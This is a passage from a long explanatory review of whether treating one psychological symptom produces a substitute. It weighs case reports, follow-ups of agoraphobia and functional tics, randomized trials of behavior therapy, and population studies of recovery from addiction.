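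If the attention that used to follow screaming now follows nagging, the boy nags 45 times an hour and his total stays at 50. This is complete substitution, and it can occur without any conflict inside the boy because it requires only that attention still be available after the treatment and that another response can produce it.

A mother could bring this about without intending to. The figure of 21.4 holds only if nagging earns 30 units an hour however much of it he does. At the start, however, each problem response earned him two units. If his mother still gives two units for every nag and every blow, more nagging earns more attention, which leads to still more nagging. Herrnstein described this kind of feedback for arrangements that reward a fixed proportion of responses. With these numbers, the rates settle at 37.5 nags and 12.5 blows an hour. The total is 50 again, but the boy has stopped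 screaming and hits his sister two and a half times as often as before.

The last two rows show the value of teaching him to ask. If polite requests earn all 100 units and the problem behaviors earn nothing, he makes 50 requests an hour and the problem behaviors fall to zero. His mother may be unable to ignore hitting, but if nagging and hitting still earn 30 and 10 units while requests earn 100, both fall below their original rates. His behavior would eventually settle at these rates, but the equation doesn't predict how long that would take or how bad the screaming would get in the meantime.

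### How well the equation describes people

McDowell reviewed experiments by Bradshaw, Szabadi and Bevan in which people pressed buttons for money. Across 20 sets of data, the equation accounted for an average of 96 percent of the variation in how fast they pressed, somewhat better than it did for pigeons and rats. McDowell also applied the equation outside the laboratory, to an 11-year-old boy who scratched himself and whose family's reprimands reinforced the scratching. It accounted for more than 99 percent of the variation in his scratching. That figure is less impressive than it looks because it rests on four periods of observation, and a curve with two adjustable numbers will often pass close to four points.

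A more useful test for therapists is whether they can reduce a problem behavior without changing its consequences. McDowell treated a 22-year-old man with a mild intellectual disability whose defiance of his parents sometimes ended in assault. Ignoring him might have provoked an attack, and his parents were reluctant to enforce a punishment. So McDowell let him earn points, exchangeable for money, through hygiene, job and educational tasks unrelated to the defiance. Over eight weeks his outbursts fell by about 80 percent, from almost daily to about one a week. Later deducting points for each outburst made little further difference. The result is in the direction the equation predicts, but it comes from one man, and McDowell did not withdraw the points to see whether the outbursts would return.

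Free reinforcement should have a similar effect, since it adds to the background. In the invented example, giving the boy another 100 units of attention an hour, regardless of what he does, would reduce his problem behaviors from 50 to 33.3. Heinicke tested this arrangement with buttons, replacing the rewards for one response with free rewards and leaving the other responses in the class untreated. In general, all the responses decreased.

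The equation assumes that one kind of reinforcement can stand in for another, but McDowell acknowledged that some cannot. For example, an animal that gets free water may eat more and so work harder for food. Similarly, praising a boy's table manners will not stop him from screaming if he is screaming because he is in pain. The proportions are also less exact than the simple version of the equation implies. According to *Within-Session Matching Analyses to Quantify the Effects of Individualized Preferred Interactions*, animals respond to differences in reinforcement with a sensitivity of about 0.8, where 1 would be exact matching. An option that provides twice as much reinforcement therefore attracts about 1.7 times as many responses.

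### What separates this account from a hidden conflict

Both theories predict a new problem when a therapist suppresses a behavior but leaves its reinforcement in place. The worked example also resembles Freud's picture of blocked energy, with 50 problem responses an hour both before and after treatment. The theories may also single out the same patients. *Behavior therapy as a test of psychoanalytic theory* describes people who cannot learn better defenses, and Bandura describes people who know few acceptable alternatives, but a clinician would often have trouble telling the two groups apart.

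In one sense the behavioral account makes replacement inevitable. If the total amount of behavior is constant, something must fill the time a boy used to spend screaming, but that could be homework or a game with his sister. Freud's theory requires the replacement to express the same repressed wish in disguise, whereas the behavioral theory requires only that it be reinforced.

Where the problem appears can help to distinguish the two theories. If the boy's mother gives her attention to his polite requests instead of his nagging, but his grandmother still gives in to nagging, a behavior therapist expects him to nag less at home and keep nagging at his grandmother's. He would carry an unconscious conflict from one house to the other, so a theory based on that conflict doesn't explain why his symptoms should depend on which woman he is with.

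The behavioral account can also fit any result, as Lazarus's idea of incomplete treatment did, because almost any new symptom brings some attention or relief. A therapist who does not name the benefit beforehand can nearly always find one afterward. Herrnstein's background term can be misused in the same way, because researchers usually estimate it from the behavior they are trying to explain.

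## Case reports and follow-ups of treated patients

In the broom-carrying case, the reinforcement was known because the researchers had supplied it. Ayllon, Haughton and Hughes (1965), in *Interpretation of symptoms*, rewarded their patient with cigarettes, or with tokens she could exchange for them, and found that the time she spent carrying the broom depended on the interval between rewards. Nothing replaced the habit in the two years after the rewards stopped.

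The case counts against the psychiatrist's interpretation of the broom as a sceptre, but it is a poor test of symptom substitution because both theories predict that no new symptom would appear. Analysts predicted a substitute only where an unconscious conflict sustained the symptom, and here cigarettes sustained it. The woman had schizophrenia before the experiment, and the researchers added one odd behavior and then removed it, which left her roughly where she had started.

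Bandura gave an example of a bizarre symptom that nobody had deliberately induced. Lidz and colleagues described brothers with schizophrenia who believed that "disagreement" meant constipation. Whenever they disagreed with their mother, she had told them that they were constipated and given them enemas. The case is good evidence that a delusion can be learned in an ordinary way, but it doesn't show whether a new symptom appears when an old one is removed. The relevant evidence on substitution comes from patients who lost a symptom they had brought to the clinic.

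### Reports of no substitution

Kuruvilla (2010), in *Indian contribution to behavior therapy*, reviewed six decades of papers in Indian psychiatric journals. He noticed that behavior therapists in the early 1970s usually ended their accounts of follow-up with the words "there was no symptom substitution." He thought they were perhaps answering psychoanalysts' objections in advance.

One of these authors, Chopra, treated 11 patients in Australia for agoraphobia, obsessive-compulsive disorder, sexual difficulties and similar problems. He used systematic desensitization, in which the patient relaxes while facing a graded series of feared situations. All 11 improved, six of them markedly, and one relapsed. He followed them for one month to two years. A month is very little time for a substitute symptom to appear, and even if all 11 had stayed free of new symptoms for two years, the true rate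 of symptom substitution could still have been as high as one in four.

It also matters who checks for new symptoms, since a grateful patient may not mention a new problem to the therapist who has just cured the old one. *Some Problems in Behaviour Therapy* (Meyer and Crisp, 1966) describes a better arrangement at the Middlesex Hospital in London. A clinician first assessed each patient, including the psychodynamic aspects of the case, and the staff used this assessment to choose one or more symptoms for treatment. A behavior therapist then treated those symptoms while the original clinician kept seeing the patient regularly. The person checking for new problems was therefore not the one delivering the treatment, and had a record of the patient's condition before it began.

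Arthur Crisp's 1966 study of 54 patients in behavior therapy came from this department. He examined "symptom emergence," the social repercussions of treatment, and transference, the analysts' term for feelings a patient carries over from earlier relationships to the therapist. "Emergence" is a useful word because it describes a new symptom without implying a cause. But all 54 patients received treatment, so we can't tell from a count of emergent symptoms how many would have emerged without it.

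### Patients who did develop something new

On the psychoanalytic side, Wallace and Rothstein's 1975 report on a man with hysteria is only three pages long, but he was a suitable patient because Freud's theory covered hysteria and not bed-wetting.

A report of one such patient can establish that a new symptom followed the removal of an old one. But Yates had denied that the removal *causes* the new symptom. He could have accepted every fact in such a report without changing his view, because people with hysteria often have several symptoms over the years, whether or not they are treated.

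*Behavior therapy as a test of psychoanalytic theory* reported four more patients, who developed "radically new symptoms" after intensive behavior therapy. Symptoms described this way are unlikely to be old complaints that the therapist merely noticed late. But clinicians write up patients because something unusual happened to them, so these cases can't show how often new symptoms follow treatment. Four patients out of forty would be a worrying rate, but four out of four thousand would be a curiosity.

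In 1977, the behavior therapists Edna Foa and Gail Steketee described three people with obsessive-compulsive disorder in whom fears emerged during treatment. The paper's title asks whether this was "symptom substitution or deconditioning." Deconditioning is the gradual weakening of learned fears. If this was deconditioning, treatment had uncovered older fears that the first fear had hidden.

Suppose a woman washes her hands whenever she touches a doorknob. After some weeks of touching doorknobs without washing, she no longer minds them, but now she is terrified of hospitals. She may have feared hospitals all along, because she thought doorknobs carried disease from them, but had no reason to mention it while she was avoiding so much else. A careful interviewer might have learned this before treatment.

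An analyst also believes that something older lies beneath the symptom, so finding an older fear does not count against the analyst's view. The important question is whether new fears keep appearing as the therapist treats each one. A therapist who stops at the first, whether in triumph or alarm, will not find out.

### Agoraphobia and the problem of fluctuating scores

Hafner (1976) reported the highest count of patients with new symptoms, in *Fresh Symptom Emergence After Intensive Behaviour Therapy*. He followed 39 people with agoraphobia, a fear of going out or of being in public places, after a four-day group program directed at their symptoms. Twenty-six developed new symptoms during follow-up, and these patients tended to be doing worse after a year. Hafner judged that the program had harmed about 18 percent of the 39.

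The figure of two thirds is less startling given the definition of a fresh symptom, which Stern (1977) quoted in a letter to the journal under the heading *Behaviour Therapy*. A patient had a fresh symptom if her score on any scale of two questionnaires was higher than before treatment at more than one of five later assessments. Stern objected that agoraphobia is known to fluctuate without treatment, so a fresh symptom should stand out clearly from the usual ups and downs.

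This objection is serious because a patient whose condition never changes has a two-thirds chance of meeting Hafner's definition if her score on one scale varies a little at random from one occasion to the next. She has six scores, one from before treatment and five from after it. If no two are equal, the first is equally likely to hold any rank from highest to lowest. She meets the definition when at least two later scores exceed the first, which happens in the four cases out of six where the first ranks third or lower.

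It is partly an accident that 26 of 39 is also exactly two thirds. Most patients improved, which should have lowered the number of increases, and tied scores would lower it too. But the questionnaires had several scales, and each gave a patient another chance to qualify. Still, an unchanging patient can meet the definition so easily that we can't use it to measure how often treatment produces a new symptom.

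The link with poor outcome doesn't support the finding. Hafner sorted patients into three groups by how many fresh symptoms they had reported, then compared the groups on the same questionnaires, so patients whose scores had gone up were bound to look worse. Stern added that even the worst group had improved slightly on four of the five measures in Hafner's tables. The exception was dissatisfaction with their spouses, where the change was within the range of chance.

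Stern preferred to cite studies in which good effects had spread. In a 1971 follow-up of phobic patients four years after treatment, Isaac Marks found that those whose phobias had improved most had the least depression afterward. The group as a whole was no worse in general anxiety, obsessions, work or family relationships. Substitution predicts the opposite, but this study also lacks a comparison, and people who recover well from a phobia may have been less prone to depression in the first place.

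He also cited a 1974 study by Hand, Lamontagne and Marks of 25 people with agoraphobia. Two thirds of the 21 married patients had called their marriages unsatisfactory before treatment. Seven patients had to be offered help with their marriages afterwards, which a clinician unaware of the earlier dissatisfaction might easily attribute to the loss of the phobia. Relationships in the group improved on average, but some couples may have got worse, and in 1976 Hand and Lamontagne published a paper about interpersonal problems that became more severe after rapid removal of a phobia.

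Victor Meyer, Crisp's former co-author, objected to Hafner on other grounds. In the same correspondence, Meyer and Reich argued that fear of going out is usually only one of an agoraphobic patient's complaints, and not always the most important, so a standard package would miss much of what was wrong. They wrote that behavior therapy would come to an unhappy end if it consisted only of "taking people on walks." Lazarus had made the same defense of incomplete treatment, and it has the same weakness here because Meyer and Reich made it after seeing the results.

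Hafner replied that his critics could not bring themselves to admit that behavior therapy makes some people worse. He had a point, and therapists should look for such people. But a patient who gets worse after treatment may have been treated badly or too little, and has not necessarily exchanged one symptom for another.

### Functional tics

The best recent candidates for substitution come from patients with functional symptoms, which Freud would probably have called hysteria. These symptoms are real and often disabling, but damage or disease of the nervous system does not account for them. During the COVID-19 pandemic, clinics in several countries saw a surge of teenagers, mostly girls, with functional tics. These were sudden outbursts of hitting, throwing or swearing that looked like severe Tourette's disorder but had begun within days or weeks.

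Maxwell, Zouki and Eapen (2023), in *Integrated cognitive behavioral intervention for functional tics (I-CBiT)*, described eight patients at an Australian clinic, whose tics had started between the ages of 13 and 20. After an introductory phase, the patients practiced holding back their tics for a little longer each time while accepting the urge to tic. In a further phase, they applied the same acceptance to anxiety and other bodily distress. The therapists combined these two phases for three patients. Average tic severity fell from 35 to 8.5 on a 50-point scale.

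| Patient | Severity before | Severity after | Tic and stress phases | New problem reported as the tics faded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 8 | Separate | Low mood, suicidal thoughts |
| 2 | 47 | 0 | Separate | Migraines, dissociative episodes |
| 3 | 28 | 4 | Separate | None |
| 4 | 48 | 14 | Separate | Drop attacks (sudden falls) |
| 5 | 26 | 16 | Combined | None |
| 6 | 30 | 17 | Combined | None |
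| 7 | 18 | 4 | Combined | None |
| 8 | 41 | 5 | Separate | Vomiting, inability to eat |

Maxwell and colleagues counted three patients with new functional symptoms (2, 4 and 8) and mentioned the first patient's drop in mood separately. The second patient had returned to school and competitive sport when migraines and dissociative episodes (feeling cut off from oneself or one's surroundings) confined her to bed. The eighth vomited several times a day and went into hospital more than once, where doctors diagnosed an eating disorder. Both recovered. The eighth said her only reason for believing the treatment could work on her stomach was that it had already worked on her tics.

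It is less certain that the symptoms were new. The fourth patient's drop attacks started a few months after her tics, apparently before she came for treatment. The eighth patient's earlier risk factors included stomach and bowel symptoms, and the second had a history of functional numbness and paralysis. So all three had already had functional symptoms other than tics, and at least one of the "new" symptoms may only have become more prominent.

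The timing is still suggestive. In patients 1, 2 and 8, new problems appeared after the tic phase had succeeded and cleared up during or after the further sessions. None of the three patients who had both phases together developed new problems. Maxwell and colleagues concluded that if a therapist treats only the tics, the patient's response to stress may show itself in another way. This resembles Freud's account, with stress in place of the repressed wish. But the therapists may have separated the phases in patients who already had more problems, which could also explain the difference.

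Of the eight patients, the four who developed new problems had the most severe tics at the start, a pattern that chance would produce only once in 70 times. They also lost the most tics. Removing a larger symptom could create a greater need for another, as a believer in substitution would argue, but the sickest patients may simply have been the most likely to fall ill in some further way.

The cases also don't fit the behavioral account very well. Patients 5, 6 and 7 had the most obvious rewards for their tics. The fifth was a successful online gamer whose tics had become part of an online identity, the sixth found that tics helped her start conversations, and the seventh's parents quarreled less and paid her more attention when she had them. If losing reinforcement produces a replacement, these three should have been at risk, yet none developed a new symptom. The fifth and sixth kept more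 of their tics than anyone else, so perhaps they had less to replace. The eighth patient's panic attacks had largely stopped when her tics began, and she said that a tic would often interrupt one. When the tics went, the panic did not return strongly, although it had been her earlier response.

The series does not include the rate of new symptoms in similar untreated patients. If 10 percent of them developed a new functional symptom over the same period, the probability of three or more cases in a group of eight would be about 4 percent. If 30 percent did, the probability would be about 45 percent, and the series would need no special explanation. The higher rate is plausible. Other functional or bodily symptoms are so common in these patients that specialists count them in favor of the diagnosis, and in the trials that Peterson and colleagues analyzed, new tics were common even among patients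 who received only supportive counseling.

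## Controlled trials that checked for new symptoms

Randomized trials have a comparison group, which the case reports lacked. Psychologists began running such trials of behavior therapy in the 1960s, and a few checked for substitute symptoms.

### Anxious adults

In *Insight vs. Desensitization in Psychotherapy*, Gordon Paul compared behavior therapy with the insight that analysts thought necessary. His subjects were university students who were very anxious about speaking in public. Fifteen received systematic desensitization, 15 received insight-oriented therapy, and 15 received an "attention placebo" of a therapist's interest and an inert pill. Other students received no treatment. The same five therapists, who favored insight in their ordinary practice, delivered all three treatments in five sessions per student.

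Two years later Paul counted 85 percent of the desensitization group as improved, compared with 50 percent of each of the other treated groups and 22 percent of the untreated students. He had also given them questionnaires on general anxiety, emotionality and sociability, which might have revealed substitute symptoms, and found no sign of any. Athabasca University's *Systematic Desensitization*, a teaching summary, similarly describes benefits that last up to two years and spread to other areas of emotional life.

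In *Short-term analytically oriented psychotherapy versus behavior therapy*, Sloane and colleagues (1975) randomly assigned 94 outpatients with anxiety neurosis or a personality disorder to four months of behavior therapy, analytically oriented therapy or a waiting list. It is harder for an analyst to object that these patients may have had no unconscious conflict, as one fairly could about students who dread giving speeches. The patients' main complaints improved in all three groups, equally in the two treated groups and less on the waiting list.

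If behavior therapy had only replaced the patients' problems with new ones, their jobs and relationships were likely places for the new problems to appear. The researchers found no significant differences among the groups in work or social adjustment, and only the behavior therapy patients had improved significantly overall at four months. In their book on the trial, they wrote that no patient whose original problem had substantially improved reported a new one. Their assessors had the impression that minor complaints often improved too.

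One and two years after the first assessment, all three groups had improved equally. This is reassuring about the behavior therapy patients, but because patients were held to their assigned groups for only four months, the later results don't compare behavior therapy with two years of no treatment.

Pierloot and Vinck (1978), in *Differential Outcome of Short-Term Dynamic Psychotherapy and Systematic Desensitization*, came closer to measuring what analysts cared about. They randomly assigned anxious outpatients to one of the two treatments and assessed insight and the "integration of conflicts" along with symptoms and general functioning. At three-month follow-up, they found no consistent, statistically reliable differences between the groups. An analyst would have expected the desensitized patients to do worse at least on the integration of conflicts. But the report was preliminary, and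 three months is a short time for a substitute symptom to appear.

### Bed-wetting

*Symptom treatment and symptom substitution in enuresis* (Baker, 1969) reports a trial designed to test whether treating enuresis, or bed-wetting, leads to new symptoms. Baker divided about 30 children among the alarm, a routine in which parents woke the child at night, and a waiting list, and had the children's general adjustment assessed before and after treatment. The alarm worked best. The children who became dry showed no sign of substitution, and some measures of their adjustment improved, as Lovibond would have predicted.

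Baker assigned the children at random, and his assessors did not know which treatment each child had received. But the trial scored 4 out of 10 in PEDro, a database that rates clinical trials, partly because Baker did not show that the groups were comparable at the start and did not analyze all the children in their assigned groups. Each group had about ten children, so one anxious child could change the result.

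Peterson and colleagues wrote that only one earlier study of symptom substitution, the Danish bulimia trial of 2014, had used a randomized design. They overlooked two trials that randomly assigned bed-wetters, Baker's and *Psychological changes associated with conditioning functional enuresis* (Sacks, de Leon and Blackman, 1974).

### Tics

Tics are a good test of symptom substitution because an observer can count them and behavior therapy treats them one at a time. The patient ranks his tics and starts with the most bothersome. He learns to notice when it is coming and to make a competing response, such as tensing the opposite muscles for a minute, then moves on to the next tic. The therapist also looks for everyday situations that make the tics worse. If suppressing a tic builds up pressure, the effects should show up during this treatment.

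In 2010 Piacentini and colleagues published a trial of this treatment with 126 children and teenagers. The comparison group received supportive therapy, in which patients learned about tics and could discuss them but got no advice on controlling them. Both groups had eight sessions over ten weeks. According to *Recent Advances in Understanding and Managing Tourette Syndrome*, average tic severity fell from 24.7 to 17.1 on a 50-point scale with behavior therapy, and from 24.6 to 21.1 with supportive therapy. Evaluators who did not know which therapy each patient had received rated 53 percent of the behavior therapy group as much improved or better, compared with 19 percent of the supportive therapy group.

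Peterson and colleagues combined these patients with those from a nearly identical trial in adults to look for substitution. Of the 116 people who had behavior therapy, 72 (62 percent) developed a new bothersome tic, as did 62 of the 112 (55 percent) who had supportive therapy. This difference of seven percentage points could easily have arisen by chance, since its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 6 points lower with behavior therapy to 19 points higher. The average number of new tics was 1.25 with behavior therapy and 1.26 with supportive therapy.

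These results rule out a treatment that creates several new tics for each patient it helps, but they can't quite rule out one that creates a single new tic for each. Across the two trials, 45 percent of behavior therapy patients and 13 percent of supportive therapy patients responded to treatment, so behavior therapy produced about 32 extra responders per hundred patients. If each of them had exchanged an old tic for a new one, the proportion of patients with at least one new tic would have risen by only about 14 points, because more than half would have developed one anyway. That rise is inside the confidence interval. The average number of new tics per patient would have risen by 0.32, and the data are compatible with a rise of up to 0.39.

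Two other results make it less likely that new tics replaced old ones one for one. Patients who had responded by week ten averaged 1.13 new tics, compared with 1.37 among non-responders. However, the evaluators rated each patient's overall change, so someone who had swapped one tic for another might not have counted as a responder. Within the behavior therapy group, patients who lost a tic targeted in therapy were not detectably more likely to develop a new one.

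One finding does look like substitution. Across both groups, 51 percent of the patients who lost a bothersome tic in the first five weeks developed a new one in the same period, compared with 36 percent of those who had not lost one. Peterson and colleagues attributed this to the ordinary coming and going of tics, since it did not depend on which therapy patients received. A proponent of substitution might answer that a conflict produces a new symptom whenever one disappears, whatever the cause.

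But losing a tic was not randomly assigned. People with ten tics have more chances to lose one than people with two, and they are probably also more prone to new ones. The timing doesn't support substitution either, because patients who lost a tic in the first five weeks were not significantly more likely to develop a new one in the next five.

At every session, therapists also asked about health complaints, changes in behavior and medication. The children reported 76 such events during behavior therapy and 124 during supportive therapy, and the adults reported 92 and 102. The researchers sorted the events into 25 kinds of problem across the two trials and found two significant differences between the therapies. About one would be expected by chance. Both favored behavior therapy. Children receiving it had fewer falls and sports injuries, and no adults receiving it reported irritability,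 compared with six in supportive therapy. Changes in tic medication were rare in every group.

Woods and colleagues reported in 2011 that the children's other psychiatric problems (attention deficits, obsessions and compulsions, defiance, depression and anxiety) had all improved by the end of treatment, with no significant difference between the two therapies. Six months later, children who had responded to behavior therapy were less anxious and less disruptive, got on better with others and put less strain on their families.

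The results at the end of treatment are better evidence than the six-month results, because the six-month assessment covered only responders. A child whose tics were replaced by severe anxiety might not have been rated a responder, and then would not have been assessed at six months. We also cannot conclude that behavior therapy caused the later gains, since children who respond to any treatment may be doing better in general.

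### Bulimia and panic disorder

Both disorders often occur with other psychiatric problems, so researchers can check what happens to the other problems when a therapist treats only one. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Psychoanalytic Psychotherapy or Cognitive-Behavioral Therapy*, the Danish bulimia trial, the cognitive-behavioral therapists treated only the eating disorder. After five months, 42 percent of their patients had stopped bingeing and purging, compared with 6 percent of the patients in psychoanalytic therapy. At two years the figures were 44 and 15 percent.

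At five months, the cognitive-behavioral group was also less depressed and less anxious in general than the psychoanalytic group, and had fewer interpersonal problems. If symptom substitution were occurring, these patients should have been the ones to develop new symptoms, because they had lost their original ones so quickly. By two years the psychoanalytic group had caught up. Average scores on a 63-point depression questionnaire were then 7.5 after cognitive-behavioral therapy, which had ended 19 months earlier, and 7.9 after psychoanalytic therapy, which had only just ended.

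In *Psychoanalysis or Cognitive-Behavioral Therapy for Bulimia Nervosa*, an editorial published with the trial, Hollon and Wilson (2014) saw "no indication" of symptom substitution. They also pointed out that the lead investigators had developed the psychoanalytic treatment themselves, and so had no motive to overlook substitutes. But Hollon and Wilson called the sample underpowered, and they thought the trial couldn't show whether either therapy had caused the long-term gains in general mental health, because everyone received some treatment.

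Of the 28 patients who completed cognitive-behavioral therapy, 11 had further treatment during the follow-up, and eight of these had some form of psychotherapy. The researchers did not know whether it was for the eating disorder or for something else. If it was for a new problem, these patients might be examples of the symptom substitution that psychoanalysts predict, and the extra therapy might have kept their scores down.

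Brown, Antony and Barlow (1995) followed 126 patients after cognitive-behavioral therapy for panic disorder. Additional diagnoses, such as depression and other anxiety disorders, became less common at first. Two years after treatment, they were no longer significantly less common than before it, even though the patients had kept their improvement in panic. A shorter follow-up would have suggested a lasting general benefit. However, the additional diagnoses had only returned to roughly their starting level, and substitution would require a rise above it. Without an untreated group, it is also unclear how many patients would have developed another disorder anyway.

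In 2007, Craske and colleagues tested whether treating only panic disorder makes a person's other disorders worse. They randomly assigned 65 people with panic disorder and at least one other disorder to therapy aimed only at panic, or to therapy that also addressed the most severe of their other disorders. The panic-only group did at least as well, even on the disorder their therapy didn't address, perhaps because the combined therapy left too little time for either problem. Relieving the panic did not make the untreated disorder flare up.

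### How large an effect these trials could have missed

A trial with few patients will miss a small difference between groups, and the difference will be small if only some patients develop a substitute. With *n* patients per group, a trial has an 80 percent chance of detecting an average difference of about 2.8 × √(2/*n*) standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures the spread of scores. About two thirds of people score within one standard deviation of the average.) The last column of the table shows how much worse the affected patients would have to become, on average, to produce that difference if only one in ten were affected.

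| Trial | Patients per group, approximately | Detectable average difference, in standard deviations | Deterioration needed if one in ten is affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker, bed-wetting | 10 | 1.3 | 13 |
| Paul, speech anxiety | 15 | 1.0 | 10 |
| Sloane and colleagues, neurosis | 31 | 0.7 | 7 |
| Danish trial, bulimia | 35 | 0.7 | 7 |
| Piacentini and colleagues, tics in children | 63 | 0.5 | 5 |
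| Peterson and colleagues, both tic trials | 114 | 0.4 | 4 |

Averages from trials of this size have almost no chance of revealing substitution in one patient out of ten, because those patients would have to get worse by seven standard deviations on a depression questionnaire, and nobody does. *Behavior therapy as a test of psychoanalytic theory* predicted substitution only in "a small minority." The averages can reveal substitution if it happens to most patients and makes them substantially worse, as the stronger warnings of the 1950s and 1960s implied.

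The average depression scores in the bulimia trial could hide much higher scores in a minority of patients. The confidence interval includes the possibility that the cognitive-behavioral group ended up about 3.5 points more depressed than the psychoanalytic group. That could mean one patient in five scored 17 points higher than she otherwise would have, enough to take someone from the group's average of about 8 into moderate depression. There is no evidence that this happened, but the averages don't rule it out.

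Researchers could look for such a minority by reporting how many patients in each group got clearly worse on each measure. They could also compare the spread of scores, since a few patients who deteriorated badly would widen it in their group. A rough check of the spread in the tic data shows no sign that a few behavior therapy patients developed a great many new tics. The standard deviation of the number of new tics was 1.43 with behavior therapy and 1.64 with supportive therapy.

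A larger sample does not make up for stopping too soon or asking about too few symptoms. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial Comparing Behavioral, Educational, and Pharmacological Treatments in Youths*, Rizzo, Pellico and colleagues (2018) set out to measure coexisting symptoms as well as tics in 110 young people. Behavior therapy and medication both reduced tics, while education about tics did not. Comparing the first two groups with the third is a good way to detect substitution, but the trial lasted ten weeks, which may be too short for new symptoms to appear.

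*Long term outcomes of behavior therapy for youth with Tourette disorder* describes interviews with 80 of Piacentini's 126 patients an average of 11 years after the trial, which is long enough for nearly any substitute symptom to appear. The interviewers asked how the patients' tics had changed over time, how severe they were now and how much they interfered with life. Tics had become milder across the group, but questions about tics could miss a new problem, such as an eating disorder that developed after the trial.

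## Population studies of people who recover from one addiction

The controlled trials of behavior therapy were too small to detect new symptoms if one patient in ten developed them. Research on addiction can use far larger samples, because many people have an addiction and many of them recover. Bommersbach (2022) analyzed a national survey that included 10,916 American adults who had ever had a substance use disorder, the psychiatric diagnosis for harmful or uncontrolled use of alcohol or another drug. Of these, 5,120 (47 percent) no longer met the criteria.

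Addiction is also a convenient test of symptom substitution. Bandura complained that psychoanalysts never specified what a substitute would look like, but people who treat addiction have long given a fairly definite warning that a patient who gives up one addiction will pick up another. Psychiatrists also have criteria for diagnosing the new disorder.

But recovery can involve more than removing a symptom. Many people recover without treatment, and researchers seldom know whether these people also resolved whatever had driven them to drink or take drugs. These studies therefore test the clinicians' warning more directly than they test Freud's theory.

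### The national cohort

Blanco and colleagues tested the warning in *JAMA Psychiatry* in 2014. According to a summary by Partnership to End Addiction (2014), they used surveys of almost 35,000 American adults from 2001 and 2004. They counted how many people with at least one substance use disorder in 2001 had developed a new one by 2004. The surveys covered alcohol, tobacco, marijuana, cocaine, heroin, painkillers, sedatives and tranquilizers.

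Of the people who had recovered from their original disorder, 13 percent developed a new one, compared with 27 percent of those who had not recovered. The overall rate was about 20 percent, which implies that roughly half had recovered. Mark Olfson, the senior author, said that the results were contrary to "conventional clinical lore."

Some of the 13 percent would have developed a second disorder even if they had never overcome the first, so the figure is not a rate of substitution. The other 87 percent had no new substance use disorder by the second interview, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people normally replace one addiction with another. They may have had other new problems, though, since someone who stopped drinking and began to gamble, overeat or suffer from depression would not have been counted in the 13 percent.

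Sun, Kwan and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Addiction Substitution*, used the same national survey to study people who had recovered from alcohol use disorder, and found that they were less likely to have started using opioids by the second interview. This agrees with Blanco's result but does not independently confirm it, because the data overlap.

Sun and colleagues also found an exception among recovered people in poor health, who were more likely than other recovered people to increase their opioid use. Someone who drank to dull back pain might well turn to opioids after quitting. But people in poor health are more likely to take opioids whether or not they ever drank, so the useful comparison would be with people in equally poor health who were still drinking.

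### How differences between people could hide substitution

These surveys are observational, and the people who recovered were different to begin with. In Recovery Research Institute's *Are racial and ethnic minorities less likely to achieve remission?*, people in remission were on average 47 years old, compared with 37 for people who had a disorder in the past year, and 65 percent were married, compared with 43 percent. Those in remission also had somewhat better mental health.

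In Blanco's cohort, young, unmarried men with mental health problems were the most likely to develop a new disorder. So people who tend to stay addicted may also tend to develop further addictions, whatever effect quitting has.

This could hide a good deal of substitution. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people have an addiction and half of them recover. Half of the 1,000 lead settled lives and have a 4 percent risk of developing a new addiction if they don't recover. For the other half, who lead unsettled lives, that risk is 30 percent. Suppose also that recovery causes substitution, adding six percentage points to anyone's risk. If nine tenths of those who recover are settled, the results are as follows.

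| Group | People | Risk of a new addiction | New addictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered, settled | 450 | 10% | 45 |
| Recovered, unsettled | 50 | 36% | 18 |
| **All who recovered** | **500** | **12.6%** | **63** |
| Not recovered, settled | 50 | 4% | 2 |
| Not recovered, unsettled | 450 | 30% | 135 |
| **All who did not recover** | **500** | **27.4%** | **137** |

The totals match Blanco's 13 and 27 percent. Yet in this example, recovery caused 30 of the 63 new addictions in the first group, and every person would have had a lower risk of a new addiction without recovery.

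The example works only if the trait is split very unevenly between the two groups, however. The people who did not recover had about twice the rate of new disorders. If recovery had no effect, a single trait could explain that gap only if it were at least twice as common among them, and it would have to be even more uneven to hide a harmful effect. Being unmarried is not uneven enough if the proportions in Bommersbach's survey apply here, because 57 percent is only 1.6 times 35 percent. Youth, impulsiveness, severe addiction and poor mental health might be enough in combination. Researchers can adjust for whatever the interviewers recorded, but probably not for everything that enabled one person to quit and not another.

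Relapse could also hide substitution. Suppose a man stops drinking in 2002, becomes dependent on sedatives in 2003, and is drinking again when the interviewer returns in 2004. He has replaced one addiction with another, but researchers would probably count him as not recovered, and his new disorder would add to the 27 percent. Such cases may not be rare, since Kim, Hodgins and colleagues (2021) reviewed 96 studies of recovery from addiction and found that people who substituted one addiction for another tended to have worse treatment outcomes.

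Randomly assigning people to treatment or a waiting list would solve most of this, as long as researchers counted new addictions in everyone, including those who relapsed.

### Increases and decreases in other addictions

Blanco's study counted only new disorders, but a person's other habits can also improve, or worsen without becoming disorders. Kim and Hodgins (2018), in *Component Model of Addiction Treatment*, describe an earlier study in which Hodgins and colleagues asked people who had recovered from cannabis problems about their other addictive behaviors. Thirty-nine percent reported decreases, 26 percent increases, 21 percent both, and 14 percent no change.

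Nearly half of the sample (26 percent plus 21 percent) reported increasing some other addictive behavior, which supporters of substitution could cite. Opponents could just as fairly cite the 60 percent who reported decreasing one. Both figures rely on people's memories, and an increase can be harmless, such as an extra beer at the weekend. Response covariation allows for changes in both directions, and one person in five reported both.

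People who had sought treatment for cannabis were less likely than people who had quit on their own to report increased use of other substances, and more likely to report decreases. Kim and Hodgins suggest that treatment may deal with some of the weaknesses behind all of a person's addictions, such as poor self-control. Alternatively, therapists may have told their patients to cut down on everything, or the patients may have been using more of everything to begin with.

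The 2021 review found the same mixture on a larger scale. Of its 96 studies, 68 gave statistical results:

| Result | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Other addictions decreased | 36 | 53% |
| No significant change | 13 | 19% |
| Other addictions increased | 12 | 18% |
| Some increased and others decreased | 7 | 10% |

Studies thus found improvement three times as often as substitution. Kim and colleagues acknowledged that counting significant results is a limited method, since a study of a few dozen people counts as much as a study of thousands, regardless of the size of the change. Still, if quitting had no effect on other addictions, only about two of the 68 studies should have found a significant increase by chance. Twelve is too many to dismiss easily, although studies that tested several addictions had more chances to find an increase. Substitution probably does occur in some groups,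 though it is not the usual result.

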